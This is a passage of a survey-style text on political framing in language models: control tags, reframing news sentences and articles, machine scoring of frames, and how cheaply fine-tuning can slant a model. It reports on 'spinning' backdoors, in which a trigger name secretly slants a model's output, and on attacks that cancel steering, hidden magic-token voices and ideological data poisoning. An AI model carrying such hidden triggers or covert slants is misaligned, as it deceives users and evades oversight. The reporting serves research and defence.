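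The price of sharing is leakage, in which one voice slips into another. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit without tags. Such a model has to infer the source $f$ from the context, and its prediction for the next token $s_t$ is an average over the possible sources:

$$p(s_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(s_t \mid \text{context}, f)\, p(f \mid \text{context})$$

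A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt raise the probability that the text comes from Reddit and can shift the model into a "Reddit mode". In the Millbrook example, the untagged model starts with even odds on the two papers and gives "trap" a probability of 9 percent. If the prompt opens with complaints about greedy councils, the first paper becomes 95 percent likely and the probability of "trap" rises to 15.3 percent.

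A tag is meant to fix $f$ in advance, so that the context doesn't affect the choice of source. But the tag and the text always agree during training, so the model never has to learn which to follow when they conflict. If a user gives it the second paper's tag and then three paragraphs in the first paper's style, it may still write "trap".

Even without such a conflict, tags can have only a weak effect. Mukherjee and colleagues asked their models questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They posed each question for two countries and checked whether the model's preference moved toward the right answer both times. It did for 24 percent of the pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model trained with tags, and for 21 percent with a model given the country only in the question.

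A tagged model can also come to depend on its tags. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, the tagged model had a perplexity of 9.33 on tagged articles, better than the untagged model's 9.85. Without tags, its perplexity was 10.45, worse than the untagged model's 9.97. Zellers and colleagues had guarded against this by leaving fields out during training.

Fine-tuning a separate model for each camp avoids conflicts between tag and text. But the developer has to store and update every model, and the model for a camp with little text can't learn from the other camps' text.

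### What else a tag picks up

The main weakness of tags is that the loss rewards the model for linking a tag to anything that tends to appear with it. A developer who tags articles by party wants the model to link each tag to a slant, but the parties' articles also differ in subject, length, date and layout. Several of CTRL's CNN samples begin with "JUST WATCHED", a caption from the video player on CNN's pages. Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that their model learns only correlations between sources and their contents.

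Topic causes the most trouble, because a model trained on two political camps' articles can match a camp's manner largely by changing the subject. Gupta and colleagues divided how often each word appears in one camp's articles by how often it appears in the other's. They did the same for text with positive and negative sentiment, where "excellent" had a ratio of 220 and "terrible" less than 0.01. In the political news, the most lopsided entries they list are names, including Aleppo, Ivanka Trump and Netanyahu, while "suspicion" had a ratio of 1, meaning it was equally common in both camps' articles. The two camps used similar emotional words about different people and places.

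Suppose that 30 percent of one party's articles are about immigration, compared with 10 percent of the other's. Switching from the second party's tag to the first's would make a generated article three times as likely to be about immigration, even if both parties wrote about it in identical words. This may suit someone who wants to imitate an outlet, since the choice of stories is part of its slant, but it is a serious fault in reframing, where the new text has to stay on the same issue.

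A developer can reduce the problem by tagging the topic as well. With the models that Koniaris and colleagues trained, a user can keep the topic on the economy and change only the party. Grover's headline field works similarly. But two parties' speeches on the economy may still differ in whether they discuss taxes or wages, and a broad topic label can't separate that difference from their slant. The party score in *ParliaBench* has the same limitation, because a speech can resemble a party's average by covering the party's favourite subjects.

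### From the text back to the tag

A tagged model can also run in reverse, to estimate which source a given text most resembles. Bayes' rule says how:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

A program computes the text's probability under each tag and multiplies it by the prior $p(c)$, how likely each source seemed beforehand. Suppose a sentence about the cameras has a log-likelihood of −40 under the first newspaper's tag and −43 under the second's. If the two papers are equally likely beforehand, the odds are $e^{-40} / e^{-43} = e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the first, which is a probability of 95 percent. If the second paper publishes nine times as many articles and the prior reflects this, the odds drop to about 2.2 to 1.

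Keskar and colleagues found that a prior based on the amount of training data favoured the large sources too heavily, so they treated all sources as equally likely. Given "Global warming is a lie." with its full stop, CTRL ranked Reddit's forum for unpopular opinions as the most likely source, followed by its conspiracy forum and its science forum. When they removed the full stop, a forum for simple explanations moved to the top and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The science forum also ranked in the top three for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", presumably because people there discuss both claims. Keskar and colleagues warn that attribution does not show whether a statement is true.

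Long texts make the odds more extreme. Over a 600-token article, an average advantage of 0.005 per token adds up to the same difference of 3, and small errors in the model add up too. The method also inherits the confusion between outlet and topic, so a neutral report about Aleppo would tend to be attributed to whichever outlet covers Aleppo most. And it can only choose among sources that have a tag, so it will attribute text from anywhere else to one of them.

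### Steering without retraining

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 as it wrote, without changing its weights. They attached a small scoring program to the 355-million-parameter version. The scorer was either a list of words on a topic or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Before each new token, the method shifts the model's internal activations slightly in the direction that raises the text's score. A second term keeps the output close to what GPT-2 would have written without steering, because otherwise the text soon becomes unnatural. The user can adjust the strength of the steering, and setting it to zero restores the original GPT-2.

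In the researchers' tests, this method matched and often beat CTRL and a GPT-2 fine-tuned for positive text, on both fluency and fit with the wanted topic or sentiment. It suits someone who lacks the data or computing power to train a large model. But it usually has to repeat the shift 3 to 10 times for every token, which slows the writing. A word list such as "fine", "cost" and "budget" could push a story toward an economic frame, but it won't capture what a particular newspaper tends to leave out.

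*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a method between this one and tags. Its developers also freeze the model's weights, but train a few new vectors for each category of safety rule. A user adds these vectors to the input as if they were tokens, and can combine or remove them.

### Tags for good and bad behaviour

AI safety researchers have used the same mechanism to reduce harmful text. Castillo and colleagues build on 2023 work by Tomasz Korbak and others, who tagged segments of the pretraining text as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and generating with the good tag made undesirable text less common without much loss of ability.

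*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a version that uses only a warning tag. The developers insert the tag at random points in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5 percent of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. When the model writes, a search procedure steers away from continuations in which the tag is likely to appear. This resembles attribution, because it uses the model's own estimate of the tag's likelihood to flag unsafe text.

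Tags can also keep an unwanted voice available. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on three answers to every prompt: a positive one, a negative one and a refusal. Each type is tagged with its own random string of characters. The operator's server adds the string out of the user's sight, which is meant to stop users from calling up the negative answers. But the negative voice is still in the weights, and anyone who obtains both the model and the string can use it. An operator could hide a partisan voice in the same way.

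Castillo and colleagues tried to stop the context from overriding the tag. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives its tags through a separate channel, which the part that writes text can read but not change. The tags come from a vocabulary of 844 features of meaning, and each applies to a short segment instead of a whole document. They also spliced the training documents together from different pieces, which made the context less useful for predicting what came next and the tags more useful.

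The researchers then attacked the model by adding text that another AI had written to cancel the steering. The model kept 92 percent of its steering score. A comparable model that was given the same features as a list in ordinary text kept 73 percent, and two stronger models steered by a plain prompt kept 26 and 19 percent. The steered model did slightly worse than the comparable one on most tests of general ability, and it lost most of its resistance when the attacker could alter its internal activations directly. The design doesn't commit the model to any particular values, so it could presumably make a political slant as hard to remove as a safety rule.

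### A name as a hidden tag

An ordinary name can serve as the tag instead of a special token, and the user need not know about it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed this in *Spinning Language Models*. When the input mentions a chosen person, company or brand, the altered model's output leans in a chosen direction, which they call "spinning". The model works almost normally on other inputs.

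Spinning is a kind of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. Earlier backdoors made a model give a wrong answer, which people can notice. Spinning is harder to notice because a news article has many acceptable summaries, and a spun model tends to produce the slanted ones. Spinning also doesn't need a collection of articles that already share the slant, as ordinary fine-tuning does, so an attacker could target a new product or a politician few people have written about.

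Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mostly used the word "Bolshevik" as the trigger. They measured how often a classifier found the chosen slant in the outputs when the trigger was present:

| Task and chosen slant | Normal model | Spun model | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 writing news, positive | 48.3% | 94.4% | perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4 |
| News summaries, positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 40.2 |
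| News summaries, suggesting success | 14.6% | 43.4% | ROUGE-1 fell from 41.7 to 38.8 |
| German–English translation, chosen sentiment | 31.2% | 53.6% | BLEU fell from 39.4 to 32.1 |

The summaries lost little quality and the translations lost more, as measured by ROUGE-1 and BLEU, which score how much the output's wording overlaps with a human-written summary or translation. With fifteen other names as triggers, the share of positive summaries rose by 8 to 30 percentage points. The summaries that suggest success are the closest to framing because they present the story as a success instead of just using cheerful words.

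The samples make the GPT-2 result look less impressive. The classifier that measured the slant had also guided the training, so the model could score well by repeating words the classifier scored highly. One sample about the Scottish economy uses "fantastic" four times. GPT-2 also became less positive than normal when the trigger was absent, at 34.8 percent. The summariser stayed close to normal without the trigger, but often failed to apply the slant when the trigger was present. Some stories are too grim for a summary to be both positive and coherent.

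Someone who downloads a spun model can try to remove the slant by fine-tuning it on clean data. In one test, this reduced the summariser's shift from 24 points to 3.6. Training a new model on slanted summaries passed on more of the shift, 12.5 points.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence in which the defender inserts a candidate name into many test articles and runs the model on each article with and without it. This requires no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of the slant. Another program turns the outputs into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how far apart they are. If one name changes the outputs much more than the other candidates do, the defender treats the model as spun. The researchers tested three models with "Twitter" as the trigger, using a list of 40 company names, and the method correctly identified both the models and the trigger. "Facebook"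 also stood out, probably because its meaning is close to Twitter's. An attacker can evade the test by making the outputs change less, but that also weakens the slant.

But the defender has to guess the trigger and rerun all the test articles for each guess. That is practical for the candidates in an election or the largest companies, but not for every name that might appear in the news. Because the test works by finding a name that stands out from the rest, it would probably also miss a model that slants its output about most of the names on the list.

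## Can a model give a news sentence a new frame and keep its meaning?

Language models in 2026 can rewrite a whole news article with a chosen slant and keep most of its facts. Earlier programs that swapped words or phrases could keep most of a sentence's meaning but rarely changed which aspect of the issue it was about. The system that Chen and colleagues built in 2021 replaced whole sentences, but it changed the frame largely by making up new content.

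### Swapping words and phrases

Three years before that study, some of the same researchers tried to reverse the political lean of headlines (Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018, *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*). They collected 2,196 pairs of headlines, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, from AllSides, a website that lists coverage of the same event by outlets from the left, center and right. They then trained a model to turn either kind into the other. Annotators found 73 of 200 generated headlines understandable, and judged that 83 kept the topic and had the opposite bias, so at least ten of the successful flips were hard to understand.

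Flipping a headline's bias also tends to change what it claims. In the researchers' example, Fox News said Trump was right to recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital, while the New York Times called the decision a huge mistake. These headlines take opposite stances, so turning one into the other changes its meaning. The researchers also found that political bias was hard to detect without reading at least a couple of sentences, which limits what changing a single line can do.

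In *ENTRUST*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) aimed to change the associations of an argument's words without changing its meaning. Such changes can affect opinion a good deal. They cite an older survey in which 20 percent of Americans wanted to spend more on "welfare", while 65 percent thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor".

They needed sentence pairs that differed only in this way, but no such collection existed, so they made one from 301,166 sentences in which users of a Reddit debating forum gave reasons for their views. They looked up the words in a dictionary of emotional associations and had a language model propose replacements that fitted the sentence but carried a different emotion. Then they fine-tuned BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, to turn the altered sentences back into the originals. A control code in front of each altered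 sentence named the emotion of the original word.

To reframe a new sentence, a user marks the phrase to change and sets the code to "trust". BART writes several versions, and a second program keeps the one with the highest entailment score against the original. One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. This check led the system to replace "soft power" with "diplomatic communication" instead of "military strength", which is close to the opposite of soft power.

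People rated the results from 1 to 5. The trust ratings cover 100 arguments with partisan phrases, and the fear ratings cover 50 that appealed to fear or prejudice.

| Version | Fluency | Meaning kept | Trust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument | | | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| BART without the entailment check | 3.39 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.58 |
| ENTRUST | 3.51 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 2.39 |
| Human experts | 3.72 | 3.63 | 3.71 | 2.59 |

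Without the check, the rewritten arguments were less trusted than the originals. Even with the check, some replacements changed the meaning. In a sentence about the Arctic, ENTRUST replaced "territorial claims" with "sovereign competence", but a country can claim land it has no sovereign power over. When a replacement does work, it changes the slant more than the frame, since the sentence about the Arctic is still about which countries control it.

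Haak and Schaer (2023), in *Qbias*, did not try to keep the meaning. They fine-tuned pairs of DistilBERT models, which are small and predict missing words, on 10,273 left-leaning and 7,222 right-leaning articles from AllSides. Given "Donald Trump is a", a left model continued with "fraud" and a right model with "hero". The models learned best from headlines alone. Haak and Schaer suspect that the full articles contained too many quotations that their writers disagreed with, a problem similar to the one the Middlebury team had with polemics. They built the models to imitate the search queries of people who read biased news, and they share them only on request because they fear misuse.

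### Filling in a missing sentence

Chen and colleagues argued that changing a frame usually requires writing a new sentence. They trained on the Media Frames Corpus, which holds 35,701 articles that 13 American news outlets published between 1990 and 2012. The articles cover the death penalty, gun control, immigration, same-sex marriage and tobacco, and annotators labeled passages in them with 15 generic frames. Chen and colleagues used the five most common frames, which account for about 60 percent of the labels, and reduced them to four by merging policy and politics because they often could not tell the two apart.

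| Frame | What it covers | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Costs, benefits and other financial effects | 6,605 |
| Legality | Rights, freedoms and the authority of people, companies and government | 15,313 |
| Policy and politics | Proposed policies, elections and lobbying | 20,903 |
| Crime | Laws, their enforcement and punishment | 10,726 |

Each training example consists of three sentences in a row, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, where the middle one carries a frame label. The model receives the two outer sentences and learns to write the middle one. There is a separate model $r_f$ for each frame $f$, and it produces the replacement

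$$\hat{s}_{2,f} = r_f(s_1, s_3)$$

To give an economic sentence a crime frame, the user hides it and has the crime model fill the gap.

The basic model has no way to keep the meaning of the original sentence $s_2$, because $s_2$ does not appear on the right-hand side. The model would treat two quite different sentences identically if they had the same neighbours. It can only write something that fits the gap and sounds like the target frame.

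Chen and colleagues started from T5-base, which like BART reads one text and writes another, and tried three additions to the training:

- **Framed-language pretraining.** The model first trains on text from all the frames and only then on its own. This gives it more practice, which matters most for the economic frame with its 6,605 examples.
- **Named-entity preservation.** A program extracts the names in the hidden sentence, such as people, places and organisations, and adds them to the input. These names are the only part of the original sentence that the model ever sees.
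- **Adversarial learning.** In ordinary training, the sentences around a crime sentence are often about crime too, so the model learns to copy the frame of its surroundings. To break this habit, the researchers add mismatched examples, in which the middle sentence has the target frame but comes from somewhere else. The model then relies less on its surroundings, and its sentences also fit them less well. The researchers therefore stopped this training after three epochs.

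A pilot study tested all eight combinations. Each combination rewrote 40 sentences in the economic frame, and two of the researchers rated the results from 0 (no) to 2 (yes) on whether they were coherent with the neighbouring sentences and whether they covered economic aspects.

| Additions | Coherence | Economic framing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Pretraining | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Names | 1.10 | 0.58 |
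| Adversarial | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining and names | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and adversarial | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Names and adversarial | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Adversarial learning nearly doubled the framing score and roughly halved coherence. Adding the names brought coherence back and barely lowered the framing score. But no combination reached an average framing score of 1 ("partially"), even though ten of the 40 sentences already had an economic frame.

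The GPT-2 models in this study were baselines for the new method. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-2 for each frame on all the text with that frame. They also made a second set, which they fine-tuned first on the text of all the frames and then on one. At test time, each GPT-2 received only the sentence before the gap as a prompt and wrote the next one, without seeing the sentence after the gap or the names. Its scores therefore reflect plain fine-tuning with less information, and we can't use them to judge whether GPT-2 is worse than T5 at learning a frame.

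### What the ratings can support

To score the models automatically, Chen and colleagues had them fill gaps in the original frame and compared the output with the real sentence. The best T5 version, with pretraining and names, scored 29.7 on ROUGE-1, compared with 16.4 for T5 without additions and about 12 for both kinds of GPT-2. Much of that lead came from the names, which the program had copied from the correct answer. With names excluded, the scores were 16.4, 13.5 and 10.7 respectively.

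For a second automatic measure, the researchers listed the 100 most characteristic words of each frame and counted how often they appeared before and after reframing. For the economic frame, these words made up 17 percent of the text from one adversarial version, 4 percentage points more than before reframing, and 8 percent of the text from GPT-2, 4 points less than before. But the economic list starts with "tobacco", "said" and "gun". These words reflect the five issues in the corpus as much as any concern with money, so a model can raise its score by mentioning tobacco in a story about something else.

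The main test used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They rated 60 passages, each rewritten in all four frames, again from 0 to 2, and five workers judged each one. These are the averages for the cases in which the frame had to change:

| Model | Topic | Coherence | Framing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretraining and names | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| T5, no additions | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
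| T5, adversarial | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| T5, names and adversarial | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| GPT-2, pretraining | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.57 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that their model achieves its reframing goals "well in principle". But the gap between the best model and GPT-2 is only 0.07 on a two-point scale, and the best set of additions improved T5 by 0.01. The models might well have ranked differently on another 60 passages.

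The workers also seem to have been lenient, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. The version with pretraining and names scored 0.57 for economic framing in the pilot, but the workers gave it 1.64 when it changed other frames to the economic one. They also rated its framing no higher when it kept the original frame (1.59) than when it had to change the frame (1.60), although keeping the frame should be easier because the neighbouring sentences often reveal it. Chen and colleagues report no ratings for the original sentences, so we don't know how "economic" the workers would have found an ordinary sentence from the same articles.

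Crime frames seem harder to change than policy frames. Sentences that originally had a crime frame received an average rating of 1.52 for their new frame, compared with 1.64 for those that had a policy frame. The researchers think this is because an article about a policy can also mention its costs or its effect on crime, while stories about crime share few words with the other frames.

### An example, and the request for a mark

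One passage in the study compares gay marriage with interracial marriage. The first sentence refers back to how things stood for interracial couples shortly after the Second World War. The middle of the passage, which has the policy frame, explains that interracial marriage now has strong public support and that no successful politician wants to ban it. The last sentence asks whether gay marriage is on the same path. The models had to replace the middle with something economic:

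| Model | Replacement, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretraining | Some people may have wanted to apply for visas (the text then breaks off). |
| T5, no additions | A man called Bob Greene says that gay marriage is on the same path as interracial marriage, and also that it is too different ever to be legal. |
| T5, pretraining and names | According to a new study, same-sex marriage is legal in many states, but not as legal as interracial marriage. |
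| T5, adversarial | A tobacco industry spokesman, who is suing the tobacco companies, is glad that "we're able to do this". |
| T5, names and adversarial | With workers scarce, employers have to look at skills and not at partners. Gay couples must also think about what they owe their employers, he says. |

Chen and colleagues count the last two rewrites as having changed the focus. The tobacco spokesman has nothing to do with marriage, which shows that a rewrite can pass the word-list test without staying on topic. The labour market version is much better, because hiring is a real link between marriage and the economy. But it still fails as a rewrite, because it drops the public acceptance of interracial marriage, which the comparison in the next sentence depends on, and adds a claim about gay couples' obligations that nobody in the original made, attributing it to a "he" who doesn't exist.

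The best-scoring model, with pretraining and names, did not produce an economic sentence. Part of the difficulty is that the original contains no economic facts. The three Millbrook reporters could each choose a frame and stay truthful because their notebooks held facts about fines, court rulings and deaths. A single sentence rarely contains that much, so a model will often have to add something to give it a new frame.

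The model often adds a quotation. "Said" is the second most characteristic word in all four frames, and a model trained to fill gaps in news stories learns that a quotation is likely there. In the study's opening example, the original sentence states that an immigration bill died when Congress adjourned and that nobody knew what reform would cost. The legality and crime versions both replace it with an invented remark by a spokesman for the bill's sponsors. Another output quotes "Sen. John McCain, D-N.Y." as calling something a good idea. McCain was a Republican from Arizona, and Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that he said this in that context, so a fact-checker would at least have specific claims to check.

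The researchers discuss the McCain quotation in their ethical statement. They write that users would have to check the generated text, that this cannot be expected of users in general, and that the model is not mature enough to apply. They leave a fuller solution to later work but ask that reframed sentences be "marked as such to people working with respective technology". This covers people who use the tool, such as editors, but the researchers do not mention readers of the published article or specify what the mark should look like. An editor could see the mark and publish the sentence without it, and propagandists who rewrite news have no reason to keep it. The study does not examine whether a mark could technically survive publication.

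### Rewriting whole articles

Newer models can read the entire article before rewriting it, which removes the main flaw of the gap-filling method. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite three news articles in four ways, with a neutral or an emotional tone and with balanced or one-sided framing. They define framing as how many viewpoints an article presents and how prominently. This is narrower than choosing which aspects of an issue to emphasize, such as cost or crime, though the two overlap.

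Three political scientists compared the rewritten versions with the originals on seven-point scales. Faithfulness to the original facts averaged between 6.33 and 6.75 for the three articles, and misrepresentation between 1.58 and 2.42. Gemini and Claude had already checked the versions, and the researchers had redone those that failed, so these scores are for screened texts.

The reviewers' written comments were less favourable. Several complained that versions of one article left out key details, such as an attacker's nationality, and called the omissions "misleading". For the one-sided versions of another article, the prompt told the model to omit opposing views. The model did this largely by removing content, and the reviewers found these versions a little less realistic as a result. A rewrite can therefore score high for faithfulness if what remains is accurate, even if the missing facts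 would have changed a reader's mind.

A safer approach is to fix the facts before the model starts writing. *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024) describes how Tohidi and Haider did this with coverage of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rise in March 2023. GPT-4 labelled every sentence in the articles as fact, opinion or quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral. They then removed duplicates and gave GPT a list of facts to write from. They slanted the selection by supplying 16 positive or 16 negative facts, and the framing by adding four quotations and opinions, all positive or all negative, and asking for a matching tone. This let them change the presentation while keeping the same list of facts, though the model may not stick to the list.

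*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a model could remove the frame from a news article. Liu took 60 English news articles of 180 to 260 words and listed the 6 to 10 basic facts in each. Another model, GLM-5.2, then slanted every article for or against a person or group in three ways, each at three strengths. It added loaded words, changed the subject of sentences (as in "the council fined drivers" and "drivers paid fines"), or moved information up or down in the article. It was not allowed to add or remove facts, and all 540 versions passed checks for this. This is good evidence that a 2026 model can reframe short articles and keep their content, at least when it works from a list of facts and somebody checks the results.

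Three other models had to identify the slant in each version and then write a neutral one, without seeing the original. Liu scored how well the facts survived and what share of the recorded edits the model had undone:

| Model | Fact score (0 to 1) | Edits undone | Edits undone after a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.840 | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.834 | 6.8% | 9.2% |
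| Kimi K2.6 | 0.837 | 5.4% | 6.5% |

The models left more than 90 percent of the slanting edits in place. Even when they had correctly named both the type and the direction of the slant, they undid only 75 of 1,052 edits. Changes in the order of information were the hardest to reverse, and the models undid only 1 to 4 percent of them. Longer reasoning before the answer helped one model slightly, hurt another and made no difference to the third.

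Both measures probably score the models somewhat too low. The fact score depends on matching words and numbers, so a correct paraphrase can lower it. A slanted article can also have more than one neutral version, and a model that produces a different neutral order from the original might get no credit. Kimi K2.6 is also older than Kimi K3, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. Still, an editor can't rely on models like these to restore a slanted article to its original. Kimi K2.6 also labeled 75 percent of the unslanted articles as slanted, and DeepSeek's model did so for 17 percent.

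### Scoring frames by machine

Measuring reframing requires deciding which frame a text has, and human coders do not always agree on this. The students who annotated the Media Frames Corpus worked in pairs and discussed their disagreements until they settled on one main frame per article. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, point out that the frame a pair rejected was not necessarily wrong. According to surveys they cite, many automatic methods detect subtopics instead of frames, the same confusion that put "tobacco" at the top of the economic word list.

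Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) reached about that level on the simple question of whether a one-sentence news summary has any frame. Three OpenAI models voted as a jury on 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems. They were given the prompt that had worked best in *Decoding News Narratives* (2024), which compared how well several models detect framing. On 320 summaries that an expert also labelled, the jury's kappa with the expert was 0.616. The expert agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels and saw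 a frame in 16.3 percent of the summaries the jury had labelled unframed.

Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the totals. If the jury flags 60 percent of a system's summaries, for instance, the corrected estimate is

$$0.6 \times 0.778 + 0.4 \times 0.163 = 0.532$$

or about 53 percent. The correction assumes that the jury makes the same errors with every system, which is doubtful when some systems write fluently and others produce garbled text.

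With that caveat, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than the BBC's own summaries did, without being asked to. For example, the BBC summary stated that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model wrote of "a growing scandal". In health and science, the human writers framed 31 percent of their summaries, and many of the larger models framed a higher share. Models fine-tuned on BBC summaries used frames less often than the same models without that training. Fine-tuning can evidently reduce or add framing, depending on whether the training text is restrained or partisan.

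Finding particular frames in a long article is harder. *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models* describes a test in which GPT-5 picked quotations from articles about a tax on animal-based foods and sorted them into frames. It found 75.2 percent of the frames that an expert had identified. It also proposed 50 more, of which 24 were correct frames that the expert had missed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frames a model finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 79.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same F1 score, 79.0 percent, but it found fewer frames and made fewer false identifications. Two researchers who used different models could therefore get quite different counts from the same articles. In Kunjar and colleagues' study of mpox coverage, smaller and older types of model sometimes did better than generative ones,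 and the researchers always needed human checks to decide which to use.

Errors of this size can matter less in a study of many articles than in a check on whether one particular article has been reframed, where they can't cancel out. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to annotate news coverage in near real time. Over thousands of articles, many of the mistakes will cancel out if they affect all outlets alike.

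Machine judgements can also influence the people who check them. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had ten people choose a frame for ten texts on migration, then showed them the frame chosen by Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, and its step-by-step explanation. The readers rated the explanations 4.1 out of 5 for logic, and often found them sensible even when the model had chosen a different frame from theirs. Such explanations may help a coder notice a second reading of an article. But if coders see the model's explanation before they settle on a label, their agreement with the model is no longer independent evidence that it is right.

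## How much data and money does it take to slant a model now?

Researchers have changed the political lean of a large model with 50 to 200 short examples, at a training cost of a few dollars or less. Jiang and colleagues had earlier used about 100 million words of tweets for each party to slant the smallest GPT-2. Their computing costs were already low, so the main changes since then are that developers need much less slanted text and the slanted models write better.

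### From millions of tweets to a hundred answers

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow a chosen set of values, using only 80 questions and answers (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). They took a position on each of eight sensitive subjects, for instance that standards of beauty are subjective, and hired a professional writer to answer questions in line with those positions. The answers ran from 40 to 340 words each, so they totaled at most 27,200 words.

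Human raters scored how well each text matched the chosen positions, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the gain was largest in the biggest model, with 175 billion parameters. Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned a control model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. It improved less, so the positions in the training answers mattered, not just the quality of the writing. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match among the training questions. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 was drawing on similar text from its pretraining, and wrote that "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" in this way.

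On politics, however, they chose a nonpartisan position. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested partisan positions in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (This Chen is not the one who led the 2021 reframing study.) They had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, including immigration, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other topics.

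The researchers used GPT-4 to label each new answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), then averaged the scores. Right-leaning training moved some averages by nearly the full 2 points of the scale. The shift also spread to other topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. GPT-3.5 also shifted more than the smaller Llama model.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on less data. With 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, its score fell to nearly −1 on the economy and race, and to about −0.7 on immigration, where it had started out roughly neutral. Training on 100 right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration. In another test, they mixed 1,000 slanted answers into 52,000 general ones, and the model still moved substantially, though only about 2 percent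 of the mix was slanted.

The test may exaggerate these shifts. In the prompt they list for generating answers, Chen and colleagues tell the model to give an answer that reflects "a distinct political ideology", so the scores may partly show which side a model picks when pushed to pick one. But the models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that were written by people and are scored separately.

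In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) slanted the open-weight models Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with datasets of 2,300 to 11,000 examples. They found that training on plain partisan text, which had worked on GPT-2, had little effect on these models. Question-and-answer pairs worked better. To make them, the researchers took posts from Truth Social and Reddit and had a larger model write a question to fit each one. The posts were sloppy as answers, so the larger model wrote new answers too. Part of the scoring relies on five questions, two of which are identical, so that part is weak evidence of how far the slant reached.

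The drop in data needed depends more on the model than on the date, since PALMS came out a year before CommunityLM. The smallest GPT-2 had to learn from the tweets what each party says. A much larger model was already trained on plenty of text from both sides, so the examples mainly have to show it which side to imitate.

### Slant that spreads to other subjects

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether data that looks harmless can slant a model. One question in their economics set is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer argues in dry academic prose for taxing consumption, and the left-leaning one argues for taxing capital and wealth. Neither mentions a party or a politician. Versions of Claude wrote most of the training text. The researchers checked that each answer stayed on its subject and was factually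 defensible, except for a food safety set that they made false on purpose.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set and measured two things. For a prompt $p$ and a subject $k$, the shift is

$$D_k(p) = S_k^{\text{tuned}}(p) - S_k^{\text{original}}(p)$$

Here $S_k$ is the average lean of several answers from the fine-tuned or the original model, which GPT-4.1 rated from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than a few-shot prompt does:

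$$A_k = \bar{D}_k^{\text{tuned}} - \bar{D}_k^{\text{prompted}}$$

The bar shows the average across all prompts on a subject. The prompted model is the original GPT-4.1 with five of the training examples in its prompt and an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on all topics.

The table gives the average shift over ten subjects, such as criminal justice, health, education, personal relationships and history before 1900. Negative numbers indicate shifts to the right.

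| Training set | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.20 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.19 |
| Economics, balanced | 200 | −0.05 |
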